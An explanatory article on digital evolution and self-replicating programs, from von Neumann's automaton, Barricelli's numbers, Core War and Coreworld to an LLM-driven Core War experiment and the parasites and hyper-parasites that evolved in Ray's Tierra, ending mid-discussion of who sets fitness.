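# Digital evolution and self-replicating programs: replicators without goals

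## Copying, selection and goals: the ideas the cases depend on

A self-replicating program makes copies of itself when it runs. Digital evolution is the study of how populations of these programs change when copies sometimes differ from their originals and the programs compete for the same memory and processor time. Researchers call the competing programs digital organisms. Self-copying programs have also spread outside the laboratory as computer worms and viruses, and researchers have more recently begun to ask whether language models can copy themselves.

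Populations of this kind can change in ways that look purposeful. Later programs may copy themselves faster than their ancestors did or exploit their neighbours' code, as if they were trying to stay in existence, even where nothing in any of the programs represents that aim. Biologists explain the same appearance of purpose in plants and bacteria by natural selection, and that explanation applies to programs with few changes.

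### Replicators and selection

The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word "replicator" in 1976 as a more general term than "gene". He later defined it as "anything in the universe of which copies are made" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction*, 2001). A page in a photocopier meets that definition. The replicators that matter for evolution are the ones Dawkins called active, whose own features affect how often they are copied. Below, "replicator" means this active kind.

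A replicator does not have to do its own copying. Genes replicate only with the help of elaborate molecular machinery, and a program needs at least a processor and some memory. Individual copies do not have to last long either. The sequence persists in a lineage of genes, and the same is true of a self-copying program, whose sequence of instructions researchers call its genome. One copy may disappear within a second while the genome survives in thousands of others.

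Evolution requires more than copying. In 1978 the biologist Richard Lewontin stated the requirements as three principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out. Individuals differ (variation). Offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (heredity). Different variants leave different numbers of offspring, and the resulting change in the population is selection. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, finds the same core in most of the short formulations that biologists and philosophers use. These principles don't depend on DNA, and in a program, variation can come from random copying errors (mutations) or from a person rewriting the code.

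Lewontin's list omits the struggle for existence, which Darwin thought central. Every population, even of elephants, grows geometrically until something checks it. In a computer, the limit is usually memory or processor time.

For programs that copy their whole genome, the arithmetic of selection is short. Let p be a variant's present share of the population, w its fitness (for now, the number of copies it leaves per generation) and w̄ the mean fitness of the whole population. The variant's share in the next generation is

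p' = p·w/w̄

Suppose a variant makes up 1% of a population and leaves 1.1 copies for every copy that another program leaves. Mean fitness is then 0.01 × 1.1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.001, and the variant's share rises from 1% to about 1.1% in one generation. The ratio of the variant to all other programs starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 every generation. Since 1.1⁴⁸ is about 97, the variant holds 49.5% of the population after 48 generations, and it passes half in the next. It reaches 99% at about generation 97. Its share grows more slowly towards the end because mean fitness has risen to nearly 1.1, and the variant is competing mostly with its own copies. Throughout this process, no program compares itself with another or holds information about the future.

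Scarcity matters because the formula describes shares of the population, not numbers of programs. With unlimited memory, the slower programs could keep multiplying even as their share fell. When memory holds only a fixed number of programs, their count falls with their share, eventually to zero.

### What fitness measures, and who sets it

More exactly, fitness is the expected number of lasting copies that a variant leaves. The word "expected" answers an old complaint against Darwin's theory, that if fitness were the number of offspring an organism actually had, "the fittest leave most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, most philosophers of biology reply that fitness is a disposition, like fragility. A fragile glass may never break, and a very fit organism may die young by accident. If the variant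 in the example above had begun as a single program, it could easily have vanished before making its first copy. The formula describes what happens on average in a large population.

The word "lasting" also matters, because a count of immediate offspring can mislead. The philosopher Robert Brandon compared an organism that has two offspring every year with one that has one and three in alternate years. Both average two a year, but over two years the first line grows fourfold and the second only threefold. Godfrey-Smith pointed out that if two variants have equally many offspring but one breeds twice as fast, the faster one will spread. Digital organisms can differ in speed this way, since a program with a shorter genome has fewer instructions to copy and can finish sooner.

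How fitness is determined varies greatly from case to case. Darwin explained natural selection by analogy with breeders, who choose which dogs or pigeons will mate. Some experimenters breed programs in this sense through imposed fitness, meaning they set a score that determines which programs get copied. In open competition there is no score, and a program's survival depends on how it copies itself and uses shared resources.

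Real systems often combine selection that researchers impose with selection that arises from copying itself. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) describes Tierra, a system by the ecologist Thomas Ray, as having a single selective pressure, for rapid copying. Genomes in Tierra grew shorter, and some programs became parasites that ran their neighbours' copying code. In Avida, a later platform, digital organisms also copy themselves, but researchers can impose further selection by rewarding success at chosen computational tasks with extra processor time, which speeds up copying.

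Designers still shape open competition by choosing the instruction set, the amount of memory, the error rate and the rule for removing old programs. But they don't choose which programs will do well under those conditions, so open competition gives better evidence about behaviour that no one asked for.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Selection needs heredity, and it is hard to see how a machine could have it. The mathematician John von Neumann took up this problem in the late 1940s. He observed that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, because a machine that builds another must contain both a full description of the other and the rules for building it. By this reasoning, each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. A machine that builds itself also seems to need a description that includes a description of itself, and so on without end.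 Yet organisms reproduce, and some lineages have become more complicated over long periods.

Von Neumann outlined his answer in a talk of 1948, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, and again in lectures of 1949 that Arthur Burks later edited for von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He imagined a machine afloat among an unlimited supply of simple parts. It has a constructor A, which can build any machine X from a description of X. It has a copier B, which duplicates descriptions, and a controller C, which switches A and B on in the right order. The description, written φ(X), is a chain of parts that works like a punched tape. In the 1949 version the machine reproduces as follows:

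1. C makes B turn the description into two copies.
2. C makes A build X from one of the copies, which A uses up in the process.
3. C attaches the remaining copy to X and cuts both loose.

Now let X be A + B + C. When supplied with φ(A + B + C), the machine builds another A + B + C and gives it a copy of that description. Burks added that with only two copies of the description, the parent ends up with none and cannot repeat the process, and that a third copy lets it start again.

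The machine avoids the endless regress by using the description in two ways. The constructor reads it as instructions, while the copier duplicates it without interpreting it, so the description never has to contain a description of itself. Taylor and Dorin, in their history *From Idea to Reality*, treat this double use as the fundamental feature of the design. A simpler, related example is the quine, a program that prints its own source code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) explain in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that a quine contains a piece of text that serves as both a template and the material that fills it.

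The double use also explains why errors in the description are inherited. If a random change alters one element of φ, the constructor follows the altered instruction, so the offspring differs from its parent. The copier also duplicates the alteration, so the offspring can pass it on. Damage to the parent's body will usually stop the machine from reproducing fully, but it does not enter the description, so any sound offspring the machine still builds will not carry it.

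Most inherited errors do harm. An error in the description of A, B or C will probably make the next generation sterile. To show how a change could be harmless, von Neumann added a device D, which the machine builds as a by-product while it reproduces. A machine with an error in its description of D makes D' instead but still reproduces, and its descendants do the same. Errors are especially harmful in ordinary computer code, which is so brittle that almost any random change stops it working.

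Von Neumann proposed that a self-reproducing system must be capable of inheritable mutation, because he wanted to exclude growing crystals, which also make more of themselves. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, give the similar example of red dye, which spreads through water but which nobody calls an organism. They also proved that computing power is not enough for self-replication. They constructed a simulated world that can carry out any computation a computer can, but in which no pattern of the kind they define can replicate, because its computing units halt whenever they meet one another or enter each other's territory.

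When von Neumann died in 1957, he had begun only one detailed model, a grid of cells in which the machine and its tape would have occupied roughly 200,000 squares. Pesavento published the first working version, somewhat simplified, in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* in 1995. Self-copying programs had by then existed for decades, because a program only has to write a sequence of numbers into another stretch of memory, which is much easier than collecting and assembling parts. Many digital organisms also have no separate body and description. The computer runs the genome as instructions, and the same genome is copied, so an error anywhere in it passes to the next generation, provided that the program can still copy.

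### Virtual machines, worms and viruses

Most digital organisms run in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, where they have no access to the real machine. The principle comes from Alan Turing, who showed in the 1930s that one suitably built machine can imitate any other, given a description of it. Virtual machines are useful for research on evolution because their designers can invent an instruction set that tolerates random changes better than real machine code does, and because the programs cannot spread to other people's computers.

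Worms and viruses have no such enclosure. A worm is an independent program that spreads copies of itself from computer to computer. The Morris worm of 1988 is the best-known early example. A computer virus inserts copies of its code into other programs or documents and runs when someone runs or opens them. Both are replicators in the full sense, since the way they are written affects how many copies they leave. Fortuna and colleagues credit the viruses of the 1980s with inspiring research on digital life, but note that they did not evolve. Those viruses copied themselves faithfully, so no new variants arose for selection to act on.

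### Persistence without a goal

People discussing self-copying programs tend to confuse three things: a program that copies itself, a lineage that gets better at lasting, and an agent that represents its own survival and acts to secure it. A program can copy itself for years without improving, as early computer viruses did. A lineage can improve even if none of its members has a goal, meaning a represented outcome that a system uses to choose among actions. An agent could have survival as a goal without ever copying itself.

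An imaginary case illustrates the difference between the lineage and the agent. Suppose a technician regularly erases programs in the lower half of a computer's memory. Some self-copying programs happen to place their copies at higher addresses and others at lower ones, and the copies inherit this tendency. The erasures remove more of the programs that write downwards, so after enough generations nearly every program writes upwards. This is persistence-promoting behaviour because it keeps the lineage in existence, but no program contains anything that represents the technician, the erasures or its own survival.

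Then the technician switches to erasing the upper half. The lineage keeps writing upwards, and its numbers collapse. It recovers only if a copying error produces a program that writes downwards before the last copy disappears. An agent with survival as a goal could change direction as soon as it learned of the switch.

The test can fail, because selection might already have produced a program with a built-in rule to check where erasures occur and write elsewhere. That program would also change direction promptly, but it would have only one response tied to one condition, and the rule would not help if the technician began erasing programs by size instead. Telling a large stock of such rules from a goal requires examining how the program selects its actions, not only how well it survives.

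Evolutionary vocabulary makes it easier to attribute goals to replicators that have none. In Dawkins's "selfish gene", "selfish" refers to competition between alternative versions of a gene for the same place on a chromosome, and it implies no motive. Von Neumann suggested that organisms are common because they reproduce, which explains their numbers without any goal. Philosophers value Darwin's theory partly because it gives a purely causal account of features that seem to exist for a purpose. Selection did produce animals that recognise danger and plan how to avoid it, so a lineage without goals can in time give rise to agents that have them, but a claim that this has happened needs its own evidence.

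Five questions distinguish these possibilities in any particular case. The first is who wrote the copier. If a person did, the ability to replicate is no evidence of what selection can create. The second is where the variation came from. Selection can act on both random errors and a programmer's revisions, but a revision may reflect the programmer's foresight. The third is what was scarce, so that one program's success came at another's expense. The fourth is whether fitness was determined by an experimenter's score or by the competition itself. The fifth is what evolved that nobody had planned. This is usually the hardest to answer, because it requires knowing what the designers put in and what they expected to happen.

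## Self-copying numbers and competing programs before Tierra

### Barricelli's numbers

While von Neumann's self-reproducing machine was still a design on paper, Nils Aall Barricelli was running self-copying numbers on a computer. Barricelli, a mathematician and viral geneticist, had obtained time on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to Dyson's *Barricelli's Universe*, Barricelli began at 10:38 p.m. on 3 March 1953 by loading random numbers he had generated with a shuffled deck of cards.

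Barricelli was testing a theory about how life began. He thought that genes descended from separate, virus-like replicators that had come to depend on one another, a process called symbiogenesis. In *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*, published in Italian in 1954 and in English translation in 2026, he argued that mutation and selection could not by themselves start a process like biological evolution. If numbers only copied themselves and mutated, selection would act on them, but the survivors would still be single numbers, however long the process ran. So he wrote rules under which a number could copy itself only with the help of a different number.

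He set out these rules in *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962). Each generation is a row of squares, and each square is empty or holds a whole number. A number moves by its own value, so in the next row a 5 appears five squares to the right and a −3 three squares to the left. If the square directly above its landing place holds a different number, m, the moving number also leaves a copy m squares from where it started. If that copy also falls below a different number, the rule applies again. Two different numbers that land on the same square destroy each other, while two equal ones merge.

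Suppose square 10 holds 1, square 11 holds −1 and the rest of the row is empty. The 1 moves right to square 11 of the next row, below the −1, so a copy appears in square 9, one to the left of where the 1 started. The −1 moves left to square 10, below the 1, and its copy appears in square 12. The new row reads 1, −1, 1, −1, and the row after that has three such pairs. A 1 by itself would keep moving right without being copied.

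Barricelli called a stable, self-copying combination of this kind a symbioorganism. In one run, the numbers 5, 1 and −3 settled within a few generations into a repeating block of eight squares (5, −3, 1, −3, empty, −3, 1, empty). Related blocks could exchange numbers when they met. For example, (9, −11, 1, −7) on the left and (5, −11, 1, −3) on the right combined to produce (5, −11, 1, −7), which Barricelli compared to crossbreeding.

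No new number can appear under these rules, so Barricelli introduced mutation by putting new numbers into some of the squares where others had collided. One of his rules made the new number equal to the distance between the nearest numbers to the left and right in the row above, with a minus sign if their signs differed. This rule involved no chance, though he had also tried random mutations, with comparable results.

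Barricelli started one run with 1s, −1s and empty squares, assigned by tossing two coins, and several symbioorganisms formed within 100 generations. One of them lost its numbers one by one when he ran it alone, but it copied itself normally among pairs of 1 and −1, gradually destroying the pairs. He called it a parasite. Parasites were common, and they often ended an experiment by wiping out their hosts and then dying out themselves.

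Barricelli's larger runs, at Princeton in 1953, 1954 and 1956, used rows of 512 numbers and continued for more than 5,000 generations. The first difficulty was that one primitive variety would fill the whole row within a few hundred generations. No more collisions could then produce mutations, and evolution stopped. He prevented this by applying different mutation rules to different stretches of the row. He also ran several rows in parallel and swapped segments between them every 200 or 500 generations. He admitted that he did not fully understand why this worked, and that later attempts were more likely than not to fail unless he used the same combination of rules. *Evolving Symbiosis* (2026) reports replications of his one-dimensional experiments and an extension to two dimensions.

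Barricelli's best evidence of improvement came from contests between early and late patterns. He placed a pattern from generation 1,800 in part of a row and one of the same type from generation 5,000 in the rest, and within 24 generations the later pattern had taken the whole row. The pattern with the longest history also won both of his other tests. Three contests are little evidence of how the winners would do under other rules. But the later patterns were better at competing for squares, even though Barricelli had set no score.

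Barricelli warned at the start of the 1962 paper that his numerical organisms were not alive and that his biological terms were "in no case identical to biological concepts". He was bolder in a 1961 paper, quoted in Nautilus' *Meet the Father of Digital Life*, where he claimed to have made numerical organisms "with properties startlingly similar to living organisms". "Parasite" is the best justified of his terms, since the pattern depended on another replicator to get copied and nobody had designed it to do so. "Symbiosis" is less impressive than it sounds, because his rules made copying impossible without a partner, and only which partnerships would last was left to find out. "Gene" is looser still, since a gene helps to build a body, while his numbers affect only where numbers appear in the next row. He even described a symbioorganism's genetic structure as "a coded survival strategy program",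 although a 5 in one of his rows represents only a distance.

### Darwin and Core War

The rules of Barricelli's world made his numbers copy themselves, but in Darwin, a game that programmers at Bell Laboratories played in August 1961, a program could reproduce only if its author had written copying code into it. Bell Laboratories' *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* (1971) preserves the rules and a letter by the three players. V. A. Vyssotsky invented the game, and M. D. McIlroy wrote the umpire program the same night. Robert Morris, whose son later created the Morris worm, wrote the program that ended the game.

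Each player wrote a species of program, and several copies of each started in a shared stretch of memory, usually 10,000 locations long. A program could query the umpire about what occupied a location, kill the program there, or claim free space for a copy of itself. Every species could protect up to 20 of its own locations, and a program that queried a protected location lost control to the program there. A player won when no other species was left.

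Copying was a tactic in this contest, and a program could sometimes win without it. One of McIlroy's programs could probe and kill but not reproduce, yet it won a few rounds. It was 15 cells long, whereas the smallest program that could also reproduce needed about 30 instructions.

Morris's program occupied 44 cells. After finding where another program began, it probed a small number of cells further in. If the probe succeeded, it used the same distance on the next program, and if it hit a protected cell, it changed the distance. New copies started with a distance that had already worked, so successful distances spread with the copies. This was a limited form of heredity, involving a single number, and Morris had written the whole mechanism in advance. Larger improvements came from the players, who had to show one another their programs after every round and could then revise their own.

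The computer scientist A. K. Dewdney reworked the idea as Core War, which he described in *Scientific American* in May 1984. Players write programs called warriors in a simple language, Redcode. A simulator places them at random in a circular memory of 8,000 cells and runs one instruction from each in turn. Unlike Darwin, Core War has no protected cells, so any warrior can overwrite any part of another. A warrior loses when the simulator cannot run its next instruction.

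Two of Dewdney's own warriors show that copying and winning are only loosely connected. Dwarf is four lines long and writes a zero, which cannot run as an instruction, into every fifth cell. It never copies itself. Imp is a single instruction that copies itself into the next cell, where the copy runs and does the same. If Imp overruns Dwarf, the simulator will usually start running Imp's instruction on Dwarf's turns as well, and two Imps then follow each other round the memory. The rules of the game make this a draw, even though Imp has beaten Dwarf completely in number of copies.

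In Core War, too, people wrote the warriors and learned from the battles. Enthusiasts had formed an International Core Wars Society by January 1987, when *A program called MICE nibbles its way to victory* described the first tournament.

### Coreworld

Core War players at a 1987 conference gave the physicist Steen Rasmussen and his colleagues the idea of using a simulated computer as a world for evolution. *Core-Evolution* (Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues, 1989) described the resulting system, which later writers call Coreworld. Coreworld kept Redcode's ten instructions but dropped the contest, so it had no winner or score.

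The main addition was mutation. Whenever the copying instruction, MOV, ran, there was some chance that the instruction it was copying would turn into any of the ten, with random arguments. The simulator also occasionally placed a new pointer, which marks an instruction due to run, at a random location so that activity could not die out permanently. At most 220 instructions could run in each update of the memory, and each needed enough local "resources", which the researchers set high in "jungle" runs and low in "desert" runs.

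They seeded many runs with one self-copying program of eight instructions. It did not last, and neither did any other handwritten program, including warriors from Core War. A change to any of the seed's instructions stopped it replicating, as did a stray pointer that entered its code. MOV instructions in neighbouring programs could also overwrite it.

The broken copiers often kept running. Some decayed into short loops that repeatedly copied one instruction until it filled much of the memory. In one run, a comparison instruction filled 2,859 of the 3,584 cells. In another, an addition instruction filled 1,323, and only 78 of the 220 pointers were still active.

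Something sturdier appeared in one of the jungle runs. After about 100,000 updates the memory contained two large clusters, made mostly of MOV and of SPL, an instruction that creates an extra pointer. MOV usually copied another MOV or an SPL, and SPL supplied the pointers that kept both kinds running. Together they occupied more than a third of the memory, and random changes hardly disturbed them. Rasmussen and colleagues proposed a measure of complexity, which they called crude, to express the difference between these clusters and the seed:

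Γ = N(D − 1)β

N is the number of interacting instructions, D is the number of different kinds of instruction among them, and β is the fraction of possible disturbances that leave the structure working. The seed scores close to zero because β is close to zero. A row of identical self-copying instructions scores exactly zero because D is 1. The mixture of MOV and SPL scores well because it is large and most disturbances leave it intact.

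But the mixture never made a true copy of itself. It kept roughly the same instructions as it spread, but their order changed. Selection could therefore do little, because a useful arrangement was lost as soon as the cluster grew. Rasmussen and colleagues said they could not claim open-ended evolution, since the process got stuck after three changes of state and their own seed had partly determined the first. Fortuna and colleagues judge that Coreworld's many unstable organisms made scientific experiments impossible, a problem that Ray reduced in Tierra by preventing programs from writing outside their own memory.

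### Digital Red Queen

Random changes to Redcode mostly produce programs that do not work. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) avoided many of these failures by having a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, rewrite the warriors. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in evolutionary biology, that organisms must continually adapt just to keep up with rivals that are also adapting.

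The procedure starts with one warrior, w₀. In round t it searches for a warrior, wₜ, that does well in battles against all the earlier warriors, w₀ to wₜ₋₁. Each warrior stays fixed once it is chosen, so later warriors adapt to earlier ones but not the reverse.

Within a round, the search sorts warriors into a grid by how many threads (separate lines of execution) they start and how much of the memory they touch. The algorithm picks a warrior from the grid and instructs the language model to modify the warrior's code to improve its performance. The simulator then runs the new version in battle. The new version takes its square in the grid if that square is empty or holds a lower-scoring warrior. Because warriors compete for a place only with others in the same square, the grid preserves odd designs that may later lead to good ones.

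A warrior scores more by outliving the others. In a battle of N warriors over T time steps, those still running at each step share N/T points equally. If one of two warriors dies halfway through, it gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5.

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 human-written warriors. Collectively, the evolved warriors could beat or tie 96.3% of this set, whereas a warrior that the model wrote in one attempt beat 1.7% on average. The average evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% on its own, which suggests that each had adapted narrowly to the opponent it had trained on.

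The researchers then ran the full procedure 96 times from different starting warriors and tested the winners against 317 human-written opponents not used in training. On average, the winners beat or tied a larger share of these opponents as the rounds went on, and one warrior beat or tied about 85% of them. Cycles in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a were 77% less common when each round used up to ten earlier winners than when it used only the latest. The players of Darwin had noticed a similar rotation, as one species after another grew and became vulnerable to the next.

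Warriors from separate runs also came to perform more alike. Kumar and colleagues recorded each warrior's scores against all 317 opponents, and these profiles varied less between runs as the rounds went on. The code stayed as varied as before, so different programs were moving towards similar general-purpose behaviour, much as mammals and insects evolved eyes independently. However, the effect is weak and appears only in statistics over many runs. The fitted trend implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Every run also used the same language model and the same kind of prompt, so some of the similarity may come from the model's tendencies as well as from competition in the game.

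Digital Red Queen imposes fitness through a score for winning, which determines which warriors the language model rewrites. The copies that a warrior makes of itself during a battle leave no descendants in the next round. The result is an arms race without open competition. The most successful warriors tended to start many threads, because an opponent has to stop every thread to win. This behaviour promotes persistence, but the researchers had selected for it directly by awarding points for every step a warrior survived.

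## Tierra: how parasites evolved from one self-copying program

Coreworld's programs mutated and competed without a score, but they overwrote one another so often that no useful sequence lasted. Thomas Ray, who had studied tropical rainforests for years before he took up programming, set out to build a simulated computer where such sequences could last. In October 1989 he visited a group of artificial-life researchers in New Mexico that included Rasmussen. As Ray recalled in *How I created life in a virtual universe* (1993), only Rasmussen had full faith in the project. The others warned Ray that ordinary machine code was too brittle and that random mutation would produce only junk.

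Rasmussen hoped to see self-replication arise by itself, but Ray wanted to know what would evolve from it, so he wrote the first self-copying program himself. He named his simulated computer Tierra, Spanish for "Earth", and first let the program run freely on it on 3 January 1990. Parasites appeared that night. Ray had expected to spend years improving the design, but he needed two years to describe what had evolved in the first runs.

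### Remedies for brittleness

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, explained that ordinary machine code is brittle because almost none of its possible programs work. He changed the simulated machine in several ways so that a larger share of them would.

One change was that Tierra's processors skip meaningless instructions, which can crash an ordinary computer. The processor records an error and goes on to the next instruction, so a damaged program at least keeps running.

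Ray also kept numbers out of Tierra's instructions. In most machine codes, instructions include numbers, such as the address of the data they use. Redcode, the language of Core War, has only ten basic instructions, but Ray calculated that there are about 10¹¹ different ones when their numbers are included. Tierra has just 32. Each takes up five bits, which have exactly 32 possible values, so flipping any bit in a program turns one valid instruction into another. A program has to build any number it needs. Ray's first program makes a 4 by setting a register (a small store inside the processor) to 0, flipping the lowest bit to get 1, and shifting the bits left twice.

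Ray also changed how programs refer to places in memory. An ordinary jump instruction contains the numerical address of its destination, which becomes wrong when the code moves. In Tierra, a jump instruction is followed by a short pattern built from two instructions that do nothing, written here as 0 and 1. The system searches outwards for the nearest complementary pattern, with the 0s and 1s swapped, and continues from there. For example, a jump followed by 0001 leads to the nearest 1110. Ray called this addressing by template. He took the idea from proteins, which don't need coordinates because they bind to each other where their shapes match.

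His last main change prevented the overwriting that had ruined Coreworld. Tierra's memory, which Ray called the soup, usually held 60,000 instructions. Each program could reserve one block of memory for its offspring in addition to the block it occupied, and no other program could write to either. But any program could read and run the code in them.

Ray used these remedies together and they worked at the first attempt, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, he admitted that he did not know which features were essential. He later compared four instruction sets that differed in how they moved information between registers. In *Digital Evolution as a Complex System* (1994), he reported that evolution was gradual in two of them and came in bursts in the other two, which also evolved further. The details of a machine code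 affect what can evolve in it, but this comparison did not test the remedies one at a time.

### Processor time, death and mutation

Every program in Tierra has its own simulated processor. A part of the operating system called the slicer goes round the programs in turn and lets each one run a few instructions. Ray could make the size of this time slice depend on the program's length, ℓ:

time slice ∝ ℓˢ

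If s is 0, all programs get equal time, which favours short ones. If s is 1, a program twice as long gets twice the time, so length gives little advantage either way. Values above 1 favour long programs.

Tierra's reaper kills programs once the memory is about 80% full. New programs join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper kills the one at the top. A program moves up a place when it causes an error, unless the program ahead has caused more. It can move down by successfully running either of two difficult instructions. Older programs therefore tend to die first, but programs that make many errors tend to die sooner. The reaper frees a dead program's memory but leaves the code there until another program writes over it.

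Variation comes from three kinds of random fault. The system flips about one bit in the soup for every 10,000 instructions that run. It also flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy, so 3% to 8% of copies of an 80-instruction genome contain an error. Finally, instructions occasionally give a slightly wrong result. For example, an instruction meant to add 1 may add 2 or nothing.

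### The first parasite

The ancestor, the program that Ray placed in the soup, was 80 instructions long. He had written it to help debug the simulator, and it did nothing except copy itself. The template 1111 marked its beginning and 1110 its end. Its copy procedure started with the template 1100.

To reproduce, the ancestor finds its two ends and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It allocates a block of memory of that length and calls the copy procedure, which copies the genome into the block one instruction at a time. A final instruction gives the offspring its own processor. The first copy takes 839 steps and later ones take 813, because the ancestor doesn't measure itself again. After about 400,000 steps, the soup contains around 375 ancestors and the reaper starts killing programs.

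Ray named each program by its length and a three-letter code for its order of appearance, so the ancestor is 80aaa. His example of how a parasite can arise begins with a single flipped bit:

1. The bit changes instruction 42 from 0 to 1. This instruction is the third part of the copy procedure's template, which changes from 1100 to 1110, the same pattern that marks the end of the program.
2. When the mutant measures itself, the search for its end stops at this false marker. It calculates its length as 45 instead of 80.
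3. It claims a block of 45 instructions and calls for a copy procedure marked 1100. Its own no longer has that template, so it can copy itself only by running a neighbour's.
4. The neighbour's code copies the first 45 instructions of the mutant. The offspring, 45aaa, can measure itself and call a copy procedure but does not contain one.

When 45aaa calls for a copy procedure, the search continues past the end of its own block. If the search finds the template 1100 in a neighbour, usually within 200 to 400 instructions, the parasite's processor goes there and runs the neighbour's code. That code copies the memory specified by the processor's registers, which hold the parasite's address and length. The processor then returns to the parasite.

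Parasites take no processor time from their host. They harm it only by competing for memory and by copying themselves faster, because their genomes are shorter. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps of a run.

### Immunity, hyper-parasites and cheaters

In some runs, programs of length 79 dominated the soup for long periods, while new parasites repeatedly appeared but failed to spread. Ray tested 79aab, one of the length-79 programs, by placing a copy on each side of the parasite 45aaa. The parasite reproduced a little and then disappeared. When he repeated the test with the ancestor instead of 79aab, the ancestor and the parasite both persisted.

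Parasites of length 51 sometimes overcame this immunity. One of them, 51aao, descended directly from 45aaa, with one instruction replaced by seven of unknown origin. It could live alongside 79aab indefinitely. Ray tested fourteen other programs of the same length and none could invade, so the extra length alone did not explain its success. Ray later explained that parasites could get around this type of immunity by measuring themselves again before each copy.

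Other hosts were not only immune to parasites but benefited from being near them. The hyper-parasite 80gai differs from the ancestor by 19 instructions, and two changes matter most. Its copy procedure jumps to 80gai's own reproduction code instead of returning the processor to the program that called it. 80gai also measures itself again after every copy, which puts its own address and length into the registers. A parasite that runs this code gets one copy of itself, and then the parasite's processor makes copies of 80gai. The hyper-parasite can then produce two offspring at once, one with each processor (Ray 1996, *hyper-parasites*).

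Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, leaving a soup full of closely related programs. Ray found that some of their descendants could reproduce only in groups. One of these, 61acg, can copy itself only if a similar program lies just before it in memory. Its jump back to the measuring code leads to a template at the end of a genome instead of the beginning, so the search finds the template in the neighbour's tail. The processor then runs off the end of the neighbour and into the start of 61acg, where it needs to be.

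This arrangement appears to have helped by allowing the programs to be shorter. The social programs were 24% shorter than the ancestor, partly because their templates had shrunk from four instructions to three. Only eight three-instruction templates exist, and relying on a neighbour's template let the programs use some of them for two purposes.

It also made another kind of parasite possible. The program 27aab, only 27 instructions long, could reproduce when it lay between two social programs. It intercepted the processor passing between them, loaded its own address and length, and sent the processor on past the measuring code, so the social program's processor copied 27aab. The sequence from the first parasites to these cheaters took about a billion steps.

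Tierra's programs did not have states of mind such as trust, although Ray's 1993 essay described hosts that tricked their parasites, became trusting and then had their trust violated. A jump in 61acg goes to the nearest matching template, whichever program contains it, and 61acg keeps no record of whether its neighbour is a relative or a cheater. A copy of 45aaa with no host nearby keeps calling for a copy procedure that isn't there, and each failed call counts as an error that moves it towards the top of the reaper's queue. "Parasite" is still an accurate word for its relationship to a host.

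### Experiments with populations

Ray wanted to study competition between these programs without further evolution, so he turned mutation off, but they evolved anyway. Parasites copied inaccurately and moved pieces of code between programs, probably because they did not distinguish living neighbours from dead or half-copied ones. Ray called this exchange sex, though he had not worked out how it happened. To keep the programs from changing, he also had to require that every offspring match its parent.

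Under those conditions, the populations of the ancestor and 45aaa rose and fell in repeated cycles. While hosts were common, parasites spread quickly. As hosts became scarce, more parasites had no copy procedure within reach, so they made errors and died, and the hosts recovered. Biologists use the Lotka-Volterra equations to describe similar cycles between predators and prey.

Ray then had programs of different lengths compete without parasites. Programs of length 79 and 80 coexisted in a small, exactly repeating cycle. In the other contests, an inefficient copying procedure was a greater handicap than a few extra instructions. The shorter program took about 6 million steps to beat one of length 93, but under a million to beat one of length 89 that needed about 40% more steps than normal to copy itself.

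The best-known of these experiments tested how a parasite affects diversity. Ray started with hosts of twenty different lengths, in a setting that favoured short programs. After 30 million steps, only the eight shortest were left. When he started again with the same community and added the parasite 45aaa, fifteen host lengths survived a run of similar duration, along with the parasite. Ray compared the effect to that of a keystone species, which keeps strong competitors from crowding out the rest. He described only one run of each kind, so the experiment shows that a parasite can preserve diversity, but not how reliably it does so.

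A later dissertation, *Increase and Maintenance of Community Diversity by Positive Frequency-dependent Predation*, examined the same question with a hand-designed predator. The predator lived on processor time taken from its prey, and the two populations again rose and fell in cycles.

### Faster copying

Ray used efficiency as a simple measure to compare progress between runs. In the experiments he reported, the settings favoured short programs and each run lasted 500 million steps. Evolution was fastest when copying mutations affected about one program in four per generation. At double that rate or more, harmful changes accumulated faster than selection could remove them, and the whole population often died.

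The shortest program that could copy itself independently was 22 instructions long and made its first copy in 146 steps. The 80-instruction ancestor needed 839 steps, 5.75 times as many. Most of the speedup came from the genome shrinking by a factor of 3.6. The ancestor used 48 of its instructions for templates, each four instructions long, while this descendant's templates were only one instruction long. The rest of the speedup came from copying each instruction in about 6.6 steps instead of 10.5.

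In other runs with the same settings but different random numbers, the programs shrank to 27 or 30 instructions and got no shorter, however long the run continued. No small change could improve them, although a better design existed. Selection acts only on the variants that arise, so it cannot favor a worse program because that program might lead to a better one later.

A run of 15 billion steps produced a more intricate program, 72etq. The ancestor's copying loop copies one instruction, updates its counters, checks whether it has finished and jumps back to the start. 72etq copies and updates three times before each check, so it checks and jumps less often. Programmers call this unrolling the loop. Ray remarked that the code was more muddled than a human would write, but its loop needed only six steps per instruction copied, compared with ten in the ancestor's.

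The same program also got extra processor time from the slicer. In this run the slicer gave each program time in proportion to the memory it had claimed, a rule Ray intended to be neutral towards length. The genome of 72etq was only 36 instructions long, but before each copy the program doubled its measured length and claimed 72 spaces. It therefore received twice as much processor time as it would have for its actual length, and selection favoured it. To keep the doubled length from making the loop copy too much, the program counted down twice for each instruction it copied.

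### Who set the fitness?

Ray claimed that in Tierra "the fitness functions are determined by the creatures themselves". Tierra does not score programs, but Ray's settings still considerably affected which ones succeeded.

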